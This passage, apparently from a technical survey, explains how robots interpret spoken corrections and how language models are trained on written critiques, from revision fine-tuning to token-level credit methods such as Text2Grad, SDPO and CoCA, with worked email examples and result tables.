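A robot can also use words to interpret a push. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to identify which features a sentence concerns and how the person's preferences differ from what the robot assumed. The robot combines this information with the push in a single update. If the person in the cup example says "keep it low" while pushing, the sentence makes height a more likely target than tilt, even if the push tilted the cup more. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, the method reduced errors in the learned preferences by over 70 per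 cent compared with using pushes alone or combining pushes and words in simpler ways.

### Sentences that change a plan

*Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) uses a sentence to change the robot's current plan directly, whereas Losey and Sumers tried to learn lasting preferences. The robot's planner is a program that looks for the path with the lowest total cost, where being far from the goal or hitting something adds to the cost. When a person gives a correction, a neural network takes the sentence and a picture of the scene and produces a map of the extra cost to give each position. The planner adds this map to the existing costs and finds a new path.

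The network also has to distinguish a new destination from a restriction on how to reach the old one. It uses a second map, called a mask, which marks the positions where the first map applies. "Go to the left of the bottle" produces a mask that covers only a route to that spot. The robot suspends its original goal, goes to the left of the bottle and then resumes. "Go slower" and "stay away from the bottle" produce masks that cover every position, so the robot keeps its goal and adds the restriction to a permanent list. If the network misclassifies the correction, the robot may abandon its route when the person only wanted it to slow down.

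Sharma and colleagues tested the method in simulated scenes containing two grocery items. The planner failed in 6.4 per cent of cases, typically because it headed straight for the goal and got stuck behind an object. One sentence from a person fixed 81 per cent of these failures, and a second sentence raised the total to 93 per cent.

These figures show that a sentence can free a stuck planner, but the robot already had its goal's coordinates, so it did not need to infer where the person wanted it to go. Success fell to 69 per cent when the robot had to work out the destination from the sentence alone, even in scenes where the planner had not got stuck. Without the mask, success fell further, to 58 per cent. The rates varied widely with the kind of instruction.

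| Instruction | Success |
|---|---|
| Go faster or slower | 100% |
| Stay away from an object | 95% |
| Go above an object | 77% |
| Go to the right of an object | 49% |
| Go to the left of an object | 45% |
| Go behind an object | 20% |

Some of these failures came from movement rather than misunderstanding. The robot reached the left side of an object in 82 per cent of short trips but only 12 per cent of long ones, and Sharma and colleagues traced most failures to gaps in the mask or small errors in the cost map along the route. But the method could not resolve ambiguous references. If the scene contained two objects of the same kind, the network drew a path to each. It had trained on only four objects, so its success rates are weak evidence of how newer robots would perform.

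### Whose left?

Words such as "left", "behind" and "tilt" depend on a point of view. Suppose a person is facing a robot whose gripper is 5 centimetres too far to the person's right. The person says "left a bit", and the robot moves the gripper 5 centimetres to its own left. The gripper is now 10 centimetres from where it should be, although the robot correctly identified the feature, the direction word and the distance.

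*No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) presents LILAC, a system in which a person and a robot share control of an arm. The person steers with a joystick that has only two axes, but the arm can move and turn in six ways, so the system uses the person's latest sentence to decide which movements the joystick controls. After the person says "Pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick moves the arm towards the book or the shelf. If the book arrives at a slight angle, the person can say "tilt down a little bit", and the stick then controls the tilt.

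Twelve people tried tasks such as shelving a book with only a few millimetres to spare and opening a drawer by a small knob. They completed significantly more tasks with LILAC than with a version that accepted no corrections or with a robot that worked alone. But when they said "rotate" or "tilt", some meant the direction from their own point of view and others from the robot's. Someone holding a joystick can see the arm turning the wrong way and reverse it at once, but a robot that acts alone would finish the wrong movement before the person could object.

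LILAC also interprets each correction separately from earlier ones, so it cannot handle "no, the other way", which many people would say after this kind of mix-up. *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) describes a robot that keeps a record of its actions. After it picked up a hex driver, a person said "Take a bigger one". The robot compared the remaining tools with that driver and chose a larger one. When told "Move a little more to the left", it takes "left" to mean its own left. This convention works as long as everyone who talks to the robot follows it.

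Newer robots can introduce another point of view, the camera's. Many run on vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction into movements. This is why a robot in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, when asked for the middle bowl in a row, took the one in the middle of its camera image.

Speakers can avoid the problem by describing directions relative to objects. "Lower toward the plate" means the same thing from every side of the table. In the tests of robot policies in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026), an AI supervisor watches the robot and has to phrase its corrections this way.

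### Choosing which level to change

A robot told to "use the other cup" needs a new goal, while one told "a bit lower" can keep its goal and adjust a movement. A robot that confuses these two kinds of correction may put down the right cup or adjust its grip on the wrong one.

Some robots have a separate model for each level. The upper model produces short plain-language instructions, such as "pick up the sponge", and the lower one turns each instruction into movements. In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), a person's spoken correction replaces the upper model's instruction, and the researchers later train the upper model on these corrections. In *Hi Robot* (2025), the upper model uses what the user says to produce the next instruction. Neither design needs a separate step to choose a level, because "use the other sponge" and "move left" can both reach the lower model as instructions, and the wording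 determines how much changes. But the lower model must already be able to carry out the correction. If it usually grasps a few centimetres too high, a better instruction may not help.

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* describes a method that makes small adjustments only to the robot's movement and leaves its policy unchanged. The researchers wrote one sentence per task and reused it each time the robot failed. In simulation, this rescued 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks but only 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. Most of the failures involved a wrong object or an incomplete plan, and a small adjustment to the movement cannot convey a correction such as "the other bowl".

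The method relies on a person to choose the level. That person first sorted the failures and wrote corrections only for those where the robot had the right object and plan. Even these corrections could do harm if the robot applied them when nothing was wrong. For a task that involved putting a mug in a microwave, the researchers replayed one correction in all 50 attempts. It rescued 5 of the 9 that had failed and ruined 8 of the 41 that had succeeded.

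A general-purpose AI model may be better at choosing a goal than at adjusting a movement. When the researchers gave GPT-5 mini the same videos of failures and asked it to write the same kind of correction, its corrections fixed none of the failures in up to ten tries. GPT-5 mini is a small model and had only a simple prompt, but the paper also cites a test in which the much stronger GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly. It did well on tasks that depended on meaning but misjudged how high to lift, what angle to approach from and when to correct itself, even when it seemed to have understood the task.

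Some systems choose automatically, but only between narrow options. Sharma and colleagues' mask separates new destinations from restrictions. LILAC uses GPT-3, an early large language model, to determine whether a sentence depends on the objects in the scene. If it does not, as with "tilt down a little bit", LILAC ignores the objects. Cui and colleagues added this step mainly so that the robot could learn a phrase like "to the left" from one example instead of one for every arrangement of objects.

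A robot may also change its plan when it has done nothing wrong. In *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction*, a model compares images from before and after each movement to check whether it went as planned. Poor lighting or the robot's own arm sometimes hid the change, and the model then triggered a new plan even though the gripper was already in the right place.

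A robot's movements may hardly depend on the words of a correction. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* includes a check for this, which pairs corrections with inverted versions that keep the same object and destination. If a robot responds to both versions the same way and still completes the task, it probably recovered by itself, so its success is not evidence that it understood the correction.

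## Training a language model on answers rewritten after a critique

A robot has to turn a correction into features, cost functions or movements before using it, but a language model can simply rewrite the text that somebody objected to. The oldest way of training language models on critiques relies on this ability. A model writes a draft, a person or another model criticises it, a model revises the draft, and developers fine-tune the original model on the revision. Only the differences between the draft and the revision indicate which words were wrong.

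### Draft, critique, revision

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tested this method on summaries of posts from the website Reddit. They went through these steps for up to 5,000 posts:

1. A model writes a summary of the post.
2. A person reads both and describes the summary's most important shortcoming.
3. A model receives the summary and the feedback and writes five revisions.
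4. The same model picks the revision that best follows the feedback.
5. The researchers fine-tune GPT-3 to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

To pick a revision, the model answers a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether the new text incorporates the feedback. The revision's score is

P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)].

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The researchers averaged this score over five wordings of the question, because a model's answer can depend on the phrasing.

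The selection helped a little. Human judges preferred the chosen revision to a random one 56 per cent of the time, against 50 by chance. Choosing the longest revision would have scored 65 per cent, probably because 77 per cent of the feedback concerned information missing from the summary. An earlier version of the method, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), chose the revision closest in meaning to the feedback. This worked when the researchers wrote the feedback themselves and said what the summary should contain. With feedback from 31 annotators it did no better than chance, plausibly because a complaint such as "too vague" doesn't resemble the text that would fix it.

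Other workers then judged whether each summary dealt with the main point of the feedback, and whether it was better than the draft.

| Summary | Dealt with the main point | Preferred to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Revised without seeing the feedback | 30.8% | 59.4% |
| Revised with feedback, picked at random | 49.6% | 63.9% |
| Revised with feedback, best of five | 57.4% | 69.1% |
| Written by a person | 74.0% | 83.2% |

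The method trains on the best of the five revisions even if it misses the critique's main point, as about 43 per cent of the selected revisions did. Many of these were still better than the drafts, so training on them could improve the model for reasons unrelated to the critique. The overall gain was modest. Judges preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3 per cent of the time, compared with 27.3 per cent for a model trained on the unrevised drafts (standard error 1.7 points for each).

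*Constitutional AI* (2022) used a model to write the critiques as well. The researchers gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered, criticised its own answer and rewrote it, following one of 16 written principles picked at random. After four rounds for each prompt, the researchers fine-tuned a model on all the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

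The revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers, although the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models did about as well when they skipped the critique and went straight to the revision. The instructions for revising already included removing harmful content, so the models could find what to change without interpreting a critique correctly. Helpfulness scores fell with each round of revision. Some of this drop may come from changes to parts of the answer that weren't harmful, but an answer that refuses to explain hacking is bound to score lower.

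### How unrequested changes enter training

Suppose a model drafts an apology for the firm with the late deliveries, and the manager comments, "The discount is too big. We never go above 10 per cent." A reviser might produce either of these versions.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Draft | We're sorry your chairs arrived two days late. The lorry broke down near Leeds. Please take 30 per cent off your next order. |
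| Revision A | We're sorry your chairs arrived two days late. The lorry broke down near Leeds. Please take 10 per cent off your next order. |
| Revision B | We apologise for the delay to your order. Please take 10 per cent off your next one. |

Both revisions incorporate the feedback, but A changes only the part the feedback refers to, while B also drops the explanation and the details of the order. A model that checks only whether the feedback was incorporated has no basis for ranking A above B.

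Fine-tuning then minimises the loss

−[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …],

where x is the request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the revision. Neither the draft nor the critique appears in it. For each token, training pushes up the model's internal score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. If the model would have written "10" with probability 0.1, the push towards "10" is 0.9. If it would have gone straight from the apology to the offer with probability 0.2, revision B pushes it towards leaving out the explanation with a strength of 0.8. The numbers are invented, but they show that the strength of the push depends on how unexpected a change was, and not on whether the manager wanted it.

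One such revision among thousands would do little harm. If a reviser's unrequested changes varied at random, many of them would cancel out, but changes that consistently went in one direction would add up. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found signs of this consistency in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They had three language models revise the first drafts of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, using the same expert feedback the students had received for their own revisions. The models shifted the meaning further than the students did, and they all shifted it in much the same direction, even when the researchers asked for minimal edits.

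In one essay, a student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the reason but keeps the conclusion. The models also received the expert's feedback, so some of the larger changes may have been attempts to follow it. A model trained on these revisions would probably learn the shared habits along with the corrections, though Abdulhai and colleagues did not train one.

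Scheurer and colleagues roughly measured how much training changed the model's writing outside the task. They had each fine-tuned model write text without any request, and compared its predictions with those of the original GPT-3. The difference, known as KL divergence, was 1.10 after training on revisions, 0.83 after training on drafts and 0.55 after training on human-written summaries. Training on revisions therefore changed the model's general writing the most, but training on drafts alone produced much of the same shift, so the revisers' edits can't account for all of it.

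*EnGRICH* (2026) tries to limit the changes through the reviser's prompt, which forbids the model to change anything the critique doesn't explicitly tell it to, even other errors. If the critique identifies a false statement, the model may replace only that piece of information. Such a prompt would favour revision A, but the essays show that models don't always obey an instruction to make minimal edits.

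### Training with the critique in view

Tayal and colleagues note that early methods left the critique out of the training examples, while later ones kept it. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, keep it and do without a revision. A model writes an answer o to a request x, and a critic writes a comment c. Training then maximises

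log π(o | x, c),

so the model learns to produce the answer when it sees the request and the comment that the answer received. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy. In the email example, the model would learn to write the draft with the 30 per cent discount if told in advance that the manager will find the discount too big. To get a good email, the user asks for one that will earn a comment such as "clear, with a sensible discount".

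Ideally, the trained model would follow Bayes' rule:

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) × P(c | x, o),

where π_ref is the original model. Suppose the original model offers 30 per cent off in 80 per cent of its emails and 10 per cent off in the rest. The manager would call the discount sensible in 5 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second. The products are 0.04 and 0.16, so a model aiming for that comment should offer the smaller discount four times out of five.

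The comment still applies to the whole answer. The model has to learn from many examples which features go with which comments, and it can learn coincidental associations. If emails with small discounts also tended to be curt, asking for a sensible discount could produce a curt email.

Something similar may have happened when Luo and colleagues tested the trained model on maths problems by asking it for answers that would earn four different comments.

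| Comment the model aimed for | Correct answers | Answers containing code |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% |
| Correct and clear, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% |
| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1% | 55.6% |

The model clearly responded to the comments. But although the top three comments all describe a correct answer, accuracy fell by almost 15 points when the comment also mentioned superfluous code. Perhaps the training answers with unnecessary code were also more often wrong. Aiming for a verbose answer doubled the use of code, even though that comment did not mention code. Each row uses a single comment, so other wordings might give different results.

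On five maths benchmarks, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 27.0 to 28.8 per cent. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone raised it to 30.4. The researchers then added further rounds, in which the model generated answers intended to earn praise and was trained on those answers paired with the comments they actually received. This raised the average to 38.7 per cent, about the same as GRPO with numerical scores from the same critic (38.4).

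Comments that praised concise answers made further rounds of training unstable. The model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for being concise and shortened them again, until the researchers removed comments about length. In a separate comparison, vague comments in the style of ordinary users were only slightly less effective than comments in the style of a professional reviewer, with averages of 32.8 and 35.3 per cent.

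### Scoring the second attempt

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, return to revisions but add a reward. A model makes a first attempt, reads a critique and makes a second attempt. One of their two methods trains the model to produce good second attempts straight from the original request. Unlike a self-teacher, which re-scores the first attempt, the model that has seen the critique writes a new one. Its advantage is

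A = reward for the second attempt − average reward for the first attempts.

If two of eight first attempts were correct, their average reward is 0.25. Measured against that average, a correct second attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one has −0.25, so training makes failed revisions less likely. GRPO would normally compare the second attempts with one another, so if the critiques had helped the model get all eight right, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from those attempts.

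This method rejects revisions that fail, but it does not separate the good parts of a successful revision from the rest. Every token of the second attempt receives the same advantage. If a reward checked only the size of the discount, revisions A and B would score equally well.

Their other method trains the model to predict the critique of its own attempt, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. It adds the loss

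−log π(c | x, y),

where y is the attempt and c the critique. To predict a comment such as "you added the second column wrongly", the model needs some internal representation of the error. The critique also provides information after every failure, whereas a reward says little when nearly all attempts fail. This loss treats the attempt as fixed and never says which of its tokens to change, so any improvement in later answers has to come through what the model learns about errors.

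Song and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, using critiques from one with 235 billion. The table shows how well the smaller model did on its first attempt, without a critique. The baselines are GRPO with one attempt, and GRPO with a critique and a second attempt.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Trained on second attempts | Trained to predict critiques |
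|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Maths (MATH500) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| Stories, out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Giving the model a critique and a second attempt during GRPO hardly improved its first attempts on these tasks. The model could learn to use a critique without learning to avoid the original error. Both new methods did better, with much larger gains on the puzzles than on maths.

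Training on second attempts worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect. Imitating only the successful revisions, which is closer to Scheurer and colleagues' method, also worked less well. But the critic was about 30 times the size of the model it was teaching, and its comments could pass on knowledge about the solution as well as locate the error, so the comparison can't separate these two benefits.

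Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, applied a similar idea to tasks without a single right answer, such as playing a character in a negotiation. Their method, DITTO, compares drafts and revisions in one group and also trains the model to make better use of feedback. Across ten tasks it averaged 0.726, against 0.678 for GRPO and 0.533 for the untrained model. In the negotiation tasks, GRPO made the model worse at keeping its character's secrets, a skill the numerical reward did not directly target. DITTO preserved this skill better, plausibly because the feedback could cover a leaked secret even when the overall score was good. Verbal feedback can therefore reduce some unintended side effects of training, even if the method never marks the words at fault.

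### Training a model to write critiques

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, also trained a model to predict critiques, but without reinforcement learning or revisions. They took 50,000 questions with answers of mixed quality and had GPT-4o criticise each answer. They then trained the model to maximise log P(c | x, y), the log probability of the critique c given the question x and the answer y. At test time, the model simply answered new questions.

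| Model | Untrained | Best training on answers | Training on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

These averages over six maths benchmarks show that learning to write critiques can make a model better at solving problems. Nobody gave the trained model a critique and checked what it changed in response, so we don't know whether it also became better at reading them. The skills may overlap, since a useful critique has to connect its words to a particular mistake, but a model could learn to spot errors in algebra and still misunderstand a manager who says "That's too much."

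The quality of the critiques also matters. Luo and colleagues tried this training with the brief, general comments they had used for their own method, such as "correct and clear", which contain almost no mathematics to learn from. The model's average on their maths benchmarks fell from 27.0 per cent before training to 9.1 per cent after it.

### The case for leaving the target implicit

Strong models can often find the part of an answer that a critique refers to without anyone marking it. In one of Scheurer and colleagues' tests, a model had to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence and leave everything else unchanged. The largest version of GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 per cent of the time, while a version with 6.7 billion parameters did so only 8.2 per cent of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors and found that newer models can usually fix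 an error once it has been identified.

Annotators also can't mark the words at fault when the fault is an omission. Most of the feedback on the Reddit summaries concerned missing information, which a reviser can add without any words being marked. Marking would take time, too. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators spent about three minutes writing each piece of feedback, almost as long as they needed to write an ideal summary. If they also had to mark the words at fault, writing the summary themselves might be quicker.

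The main objection is that a model can understand a critique and still fail to make a suitable revision. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave their annotators a separate label for revisions that address the complaint but break something else. *Seq@K* (2026) found that models given feedback on faulty code sometimes submitted the same code again. Even an unambiguous target may not be enough. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), models were told exactly how many words to add or cut, but some changed too little or nothing at all, and larger models were not consistently better.

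Tayal and colleagues warn that keeping the critique in the training data may also teach a model to follow even wrong critiques. Discarding the critique makes mistakes harder to find later. A developer who compares the draft with revision B can see that the discount shrank and the explanation disappeared, but needs the manager's comment to know that only one of these changes was a correction. Methods that attach rewards or penalties to particular spans of words are meant to record that distinction before training begins.

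## Assigning a critique to particular words of an output

When the manager objects to a 30 per cent discount, only a few words of the email are at fault. GRPO would give every token in the email the same advantage, and a model that rewrites the email might change much more than the discount. Several newer methods try to identify the words a critique refers to, so that training can change those words more than the rest. Some have a model quote the words at fault, and others measure how a model's predictions change when it is given the critique.

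### Marking good and poor spans

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2GRAD*, use quotation. They asked GPT-4o to review answers that other models had written. GPT-4o reasoned about each answer, wrote a one-paragraph critique and listed "good spans" and "poor spans". Each span had to be an exact quotation from the answer, and the critique had to support it. The researchers then trained a smaller reward model to produce critiques and lists of the same kind. When the policy writes a new answer, the reward model marks it, and each token receives a number δₜ:

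- **+1** if the token is in a good span
- **−1** if it is in a poor span
- **0** if it is in neither.

Training changes the policy's weights θ in the direction

Σₜ δₜ ∇θ log πθ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

where x is the request and yₜ is the token at position t. The part after δₜ is the change in the weights that would raise that token's log probability fastest. Tokens marked +1 therefore become more probable, tokens marked −1 become less probable, and unmarked tokens contribute nothing. In the email, "30 per cent" might get −1, the explanation about the lorry +1 and the client's name 0.

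The training is less precise than this formula suggests. Wang and colleagues use PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, which passes part of each token's reward back to earlier tokens. With the typical setting they mention, that part shrinks by 5 per cent per token. Ignoring PPO's estimate of the expected reward, a word 20 tokens before "30" would receive about 36 per cent of the penalty. This is reasonable if the earlier words committed the email to a large discount, but it also penalises any other words that came just before.

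The method also depends on the reward model marking the right words. Wang and colleagues compared the spans it marked as poor with those GPT-4o marked, token by token. Precision is the share of the reward model's marked tokens that GPT-4o also marked, and recall is the share of GPT-4o's marked tokens that the reward model also marked.

| Type of answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions (UltraFeedback) | 0.46 | 0.22 |
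| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Code | 0.84 | 0.71 |

For every 100 tokens that GPT-4o labelled poor in the UltraFeedback answers, the reward model marked 22 of them and about 26 others that GPT-4o had not. For code, it marked 71 of every 100 and about 14 others.

Code is easier partly because GPT-4o had better evidence when it made the original marks. Its instructions for code included the test results and, if the program had failed, the error output. A failed test can also often be traced to particular lines. An open-ended answer may be weak in several ways, and two careful readers could quote different sentences as the weakest. When people checked 100 examples of each type, they accepted the reward model's marks in 94 per cent of cases for code, 86 per cent for summaries and 82 per cent for UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lower figure to disagreement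 among the annotators, who had no strict criteria.

These acceptance rates are much higher than the precision figures because the standard was easier to meet. The annotators judged whether the chosen spans were reasonable, so the reward model's spans could differ from GPT-4o's and still be accepted. The model could also miss a fault without lowering its acceptance rate.

Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall, because a missed token merely goes uncorrected, while a wrong mark pushes the policy in the wrong direction. By that standard, the marks on open-ended answers are worrying, since more than half of the tokens marked as poor are ones GPT-4o would not have marked. Policies trained with marked tokens still did better than policies trained with one score per answer. When GPT-4o marked the answers without reasoning first, that lead disappeared on some tests, including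 the two in this table.

| Training | Code: tasks solved | Open-ended questions: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 22.6% |
| One score per answer (PPO) | 62.5% | 32.4% |
| Marked spans, without reasoning first | 59.2% | 28.6% |
| Marked spans, with reasoning first | 66.1% | 34.7% |

On code, training on marked spans without the reasoning did worse than no training at all. On the summaries and on two other tests of question answering, it still did slightly better than training on a single score. When Wang and colleagues labelled about 70 per cent of the tokens in the summaries instead of about 30, the policy's ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with human-written summaries, fell from 0.291 to 0.196, below PPO's 0.262. Most of the extra labels were on verbs and function words, which had little to do with what was wrong.

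Quotation is also awkward when the fault is an omission. GPT-4o criticised one summary for leaving out a writer's worry that a manuscript might be rejected. It could not quote the missing content, so it marked "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor. Its instructions allowed it to mark phrases that more important content could replace. Penalising the two phrases may make room for the missing worry, but the marks don't indicate what should replace them.

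### Re-scoring an answer in light of the feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) use a self-teacher instead of marked spans. In their method, SDPO, the model reads the feedback and re-scores each token of the answer it has already written. SERL and HINT apply similar self-teachers to an agent's turns.

In one example, the researchers asked the language model Qwen3-8B for a short Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote one that returned `list(range(1, n + 1))`. A Python range stops just before its second number, so this one ends at n. Given the feedback "Don't include n," the self-teacher lowered the probability of the tokens that made the range include n and left most of the others almost unchanged. Its prompt did not include a corrected function or indicate which tokens were wrong.

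SDPO turns these changes into advantages. For a possible token v at position t, the advantage is

Aₜ(v) = log [π(v | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)],

where f is the feedback. The top of the fraction is the token's probability with the feedback and the bottom is its probability without it. Some invented probabilities for the Python function show how this works.

| Token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
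|---|---|---|---|
| "return" | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| "+" after "n" | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Closing bracket after "n" | 0.05 | 0.80 | +2.77 |

The model did not write the token in the last row. SDPO calculates advantages for the most likely alternatives at each position, so it can signal a correction as well as an error, whereas a −1 in Text2Grad only discourages the words it applies to.

The prompt's wording matters here. SDPO's prompt presents the feedback as a response to an earlier failed attempt and asks for a correct solution, whereas the feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues treats a comment as one its answer should receive. SDPO's training also changes how the model responds to the original request without the feedback. If developers trained on the Python example, the model might start leaving out n for people who want it.

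The main test used 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The self-teacher received error messages and failed tests, and also a correct solution if another of the model's attempts at the problem had succeeded. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent for GRPO. It reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

Only part of this gain came from assigning credit to particular tokens. When Hübotter and colleagues gave every token in an answer the same averaged advantage, SDPO still beat GRPO, though by less. The feedback was useful even when the method did not locate the error. In slightly shorter training runs, they also varied what the self-teacher saw.

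| Information given to the self-teacher | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| One of the model's own correct solutions | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 44.5% |

With only error messages and test results as feedback, SDPO was about as accurate as GRPO. Much of its lead therefore depended on also having a correct solution, which a person who says "That's wrong" usually doesn't supply. Including the original attempt in the prompt biased the self-teacher towards it. 30 per cent of the self-teacher's new answers then produced the same test output as the original attempt, compared with 10 per cent when the prompt left the attempt out.

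A self-teacher can be useful even when it can't solve the problem itself. Hübotter and colleagues applied SDPO to single problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, training the model on feedback from each batch of failures. For most of these problems, the self-teacher's own answers were all wrong at first. On the nine hardest, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 41.5 per cent for sampling repeatedly from the untrained model and 35.6 per cent for keeping the feedback in a long conversation. The self-teacher's re-scoring must have moved the model in useful directions before the self-teacher could produce a correct program.

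Weaker models benefit less, presumably because they are worse at connecting feedback to their own words. SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family. Mixing in GRPO's advantages improved SDPO with the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger models.

### Credits that cancel

An answer can be good in one respect and bad in another. Developers often evaluate open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth some number of points. A judge model decides whether each answer meets each criterion, and ordinary training adds the points into one reward. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *COCA*, keep the criteria separate. Each one gets a credit budget:

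budget = (points for the criterion ÷ total points) × (result − average result).

The result is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and results are averaged over several attempts at the same request.

Suppose the firm's rubric gives equal weight to two criteria: the email should explain the delay, and the discount should not exceed 10 per cent. The model writes five emails, of which two explain the delay and three keep the discount within the limit. The email about the lorry explains the delay but offers 30 per cent off. Its budget is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = +0.3 for the explanation and 0.5 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.3 for the discount.

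Ordinary training adds these together and gives every token an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from this email, even though the judge found one thing to encourage and another to discourage. Exact cancellation is a special case, but conflicts are common. In Zhu and colleagues' training runs, as many as 54.6 per cent of medical answers and 50.4 per cent of scientific ones had an overall advantage with the opposite sign from at least one of their budgets.

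Their method, CoCA, uses the text of a criterion only to decide where its budget goes. At each position, it compares the model's predictions with and without the criterion in the prompt. It measures the difference, dₜ, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence doesn't show whether the token that the model wrote became more or less probable. Each token's weight is then

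ωₜ = T × exp(βdₜ) ÷ Σᵤ exp(βdᵤ),

where T is the number of tokens, the sum runs over all of them, and β controls how concentrated the weights are. The weights always average 1, so they move a budget around without changing its sign or its average. A token's advantage is the sum of each budget multiplied by the token's weight for that criterion.

We can see the effect on the email by dividing it into four parts of equal length and assuming that each criterion mainly affects the predictions in one part.

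| Part of the email | Weight for explanation | Weight for discount | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 − 0.18 = 0 |
| Explanation | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.66 − 0.18 = +0.48 |
| Discount | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.18 − 0.66 = −0.48 |
| Closing line | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 − 0.18 = 0 |

The average is still zero, but the model now learns to keep the explanation and avoid the 30 per cent discount. This email doesn't teach it which discount would be better, so it has to learn that from the attempts that stayed within the limit.

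To save computing time, CoCA calculates separate weights only for the two criteria with the largest budgets and spreads the other budgets evenly. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical and scientific questions and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks. Self-distillation here trains the model to match a version of itself that has the rubric in its prompt.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
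| None | 55.3 |
| Self-distillation alone | 50.4 |
| One rubric reward per answer | 60.3 |
| One rubric reward plus self-distillation | 56.7 |
| CoCA | 64.5 |
| CoCA with weights averaged across criteria | 61.7 |
| CoCA with weights moved to random positions | 53.1 |

Assigning credit to random tokens was much worse than giving every token the same credit, and worse than not training at all. Huang and Zhu found a similar but milder effect when they misplaced guidance for agents.

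CoCA also caused less collateral change. On the medical questions, the model trained with CoCA met 46.3 per cent of the criteria that the untrained model had failed, compared with 36.7 per cent for the model trained with one reward per answer. It failed 8.6 per cent of the criteria that the untrained model had met, compared with 10.8 per cent. The pattern was the same on the scientific questions.

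Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, use a simpler version of this idea to train a model that writes web applications. A judge assesses each application, describes its faults and identifies the code that is probably responsible. The method then looks for related code, such as the function around a faulty line, because the reason a button does nothing may be elsewhere in the program. If the application scored below average, the code the judge identified gets three times the normal weight and related code one and a half times.

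Here the score for the whole application decides whether its tokens become more or less probable. If an application is better than average but has a broken button, giving the faulty code extra weight would reinforce the fault. Jin and colleagues therefore leave the weight of that code at 1 and raise the weight of the unaffected code to 1.2. The faulty code still becomes more probable, but by less than the rest. CoCA can make it less probable, because a failed criterion gets a negative budget whenever another attempt has met it.

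### A better-informed teacher can lower the reward

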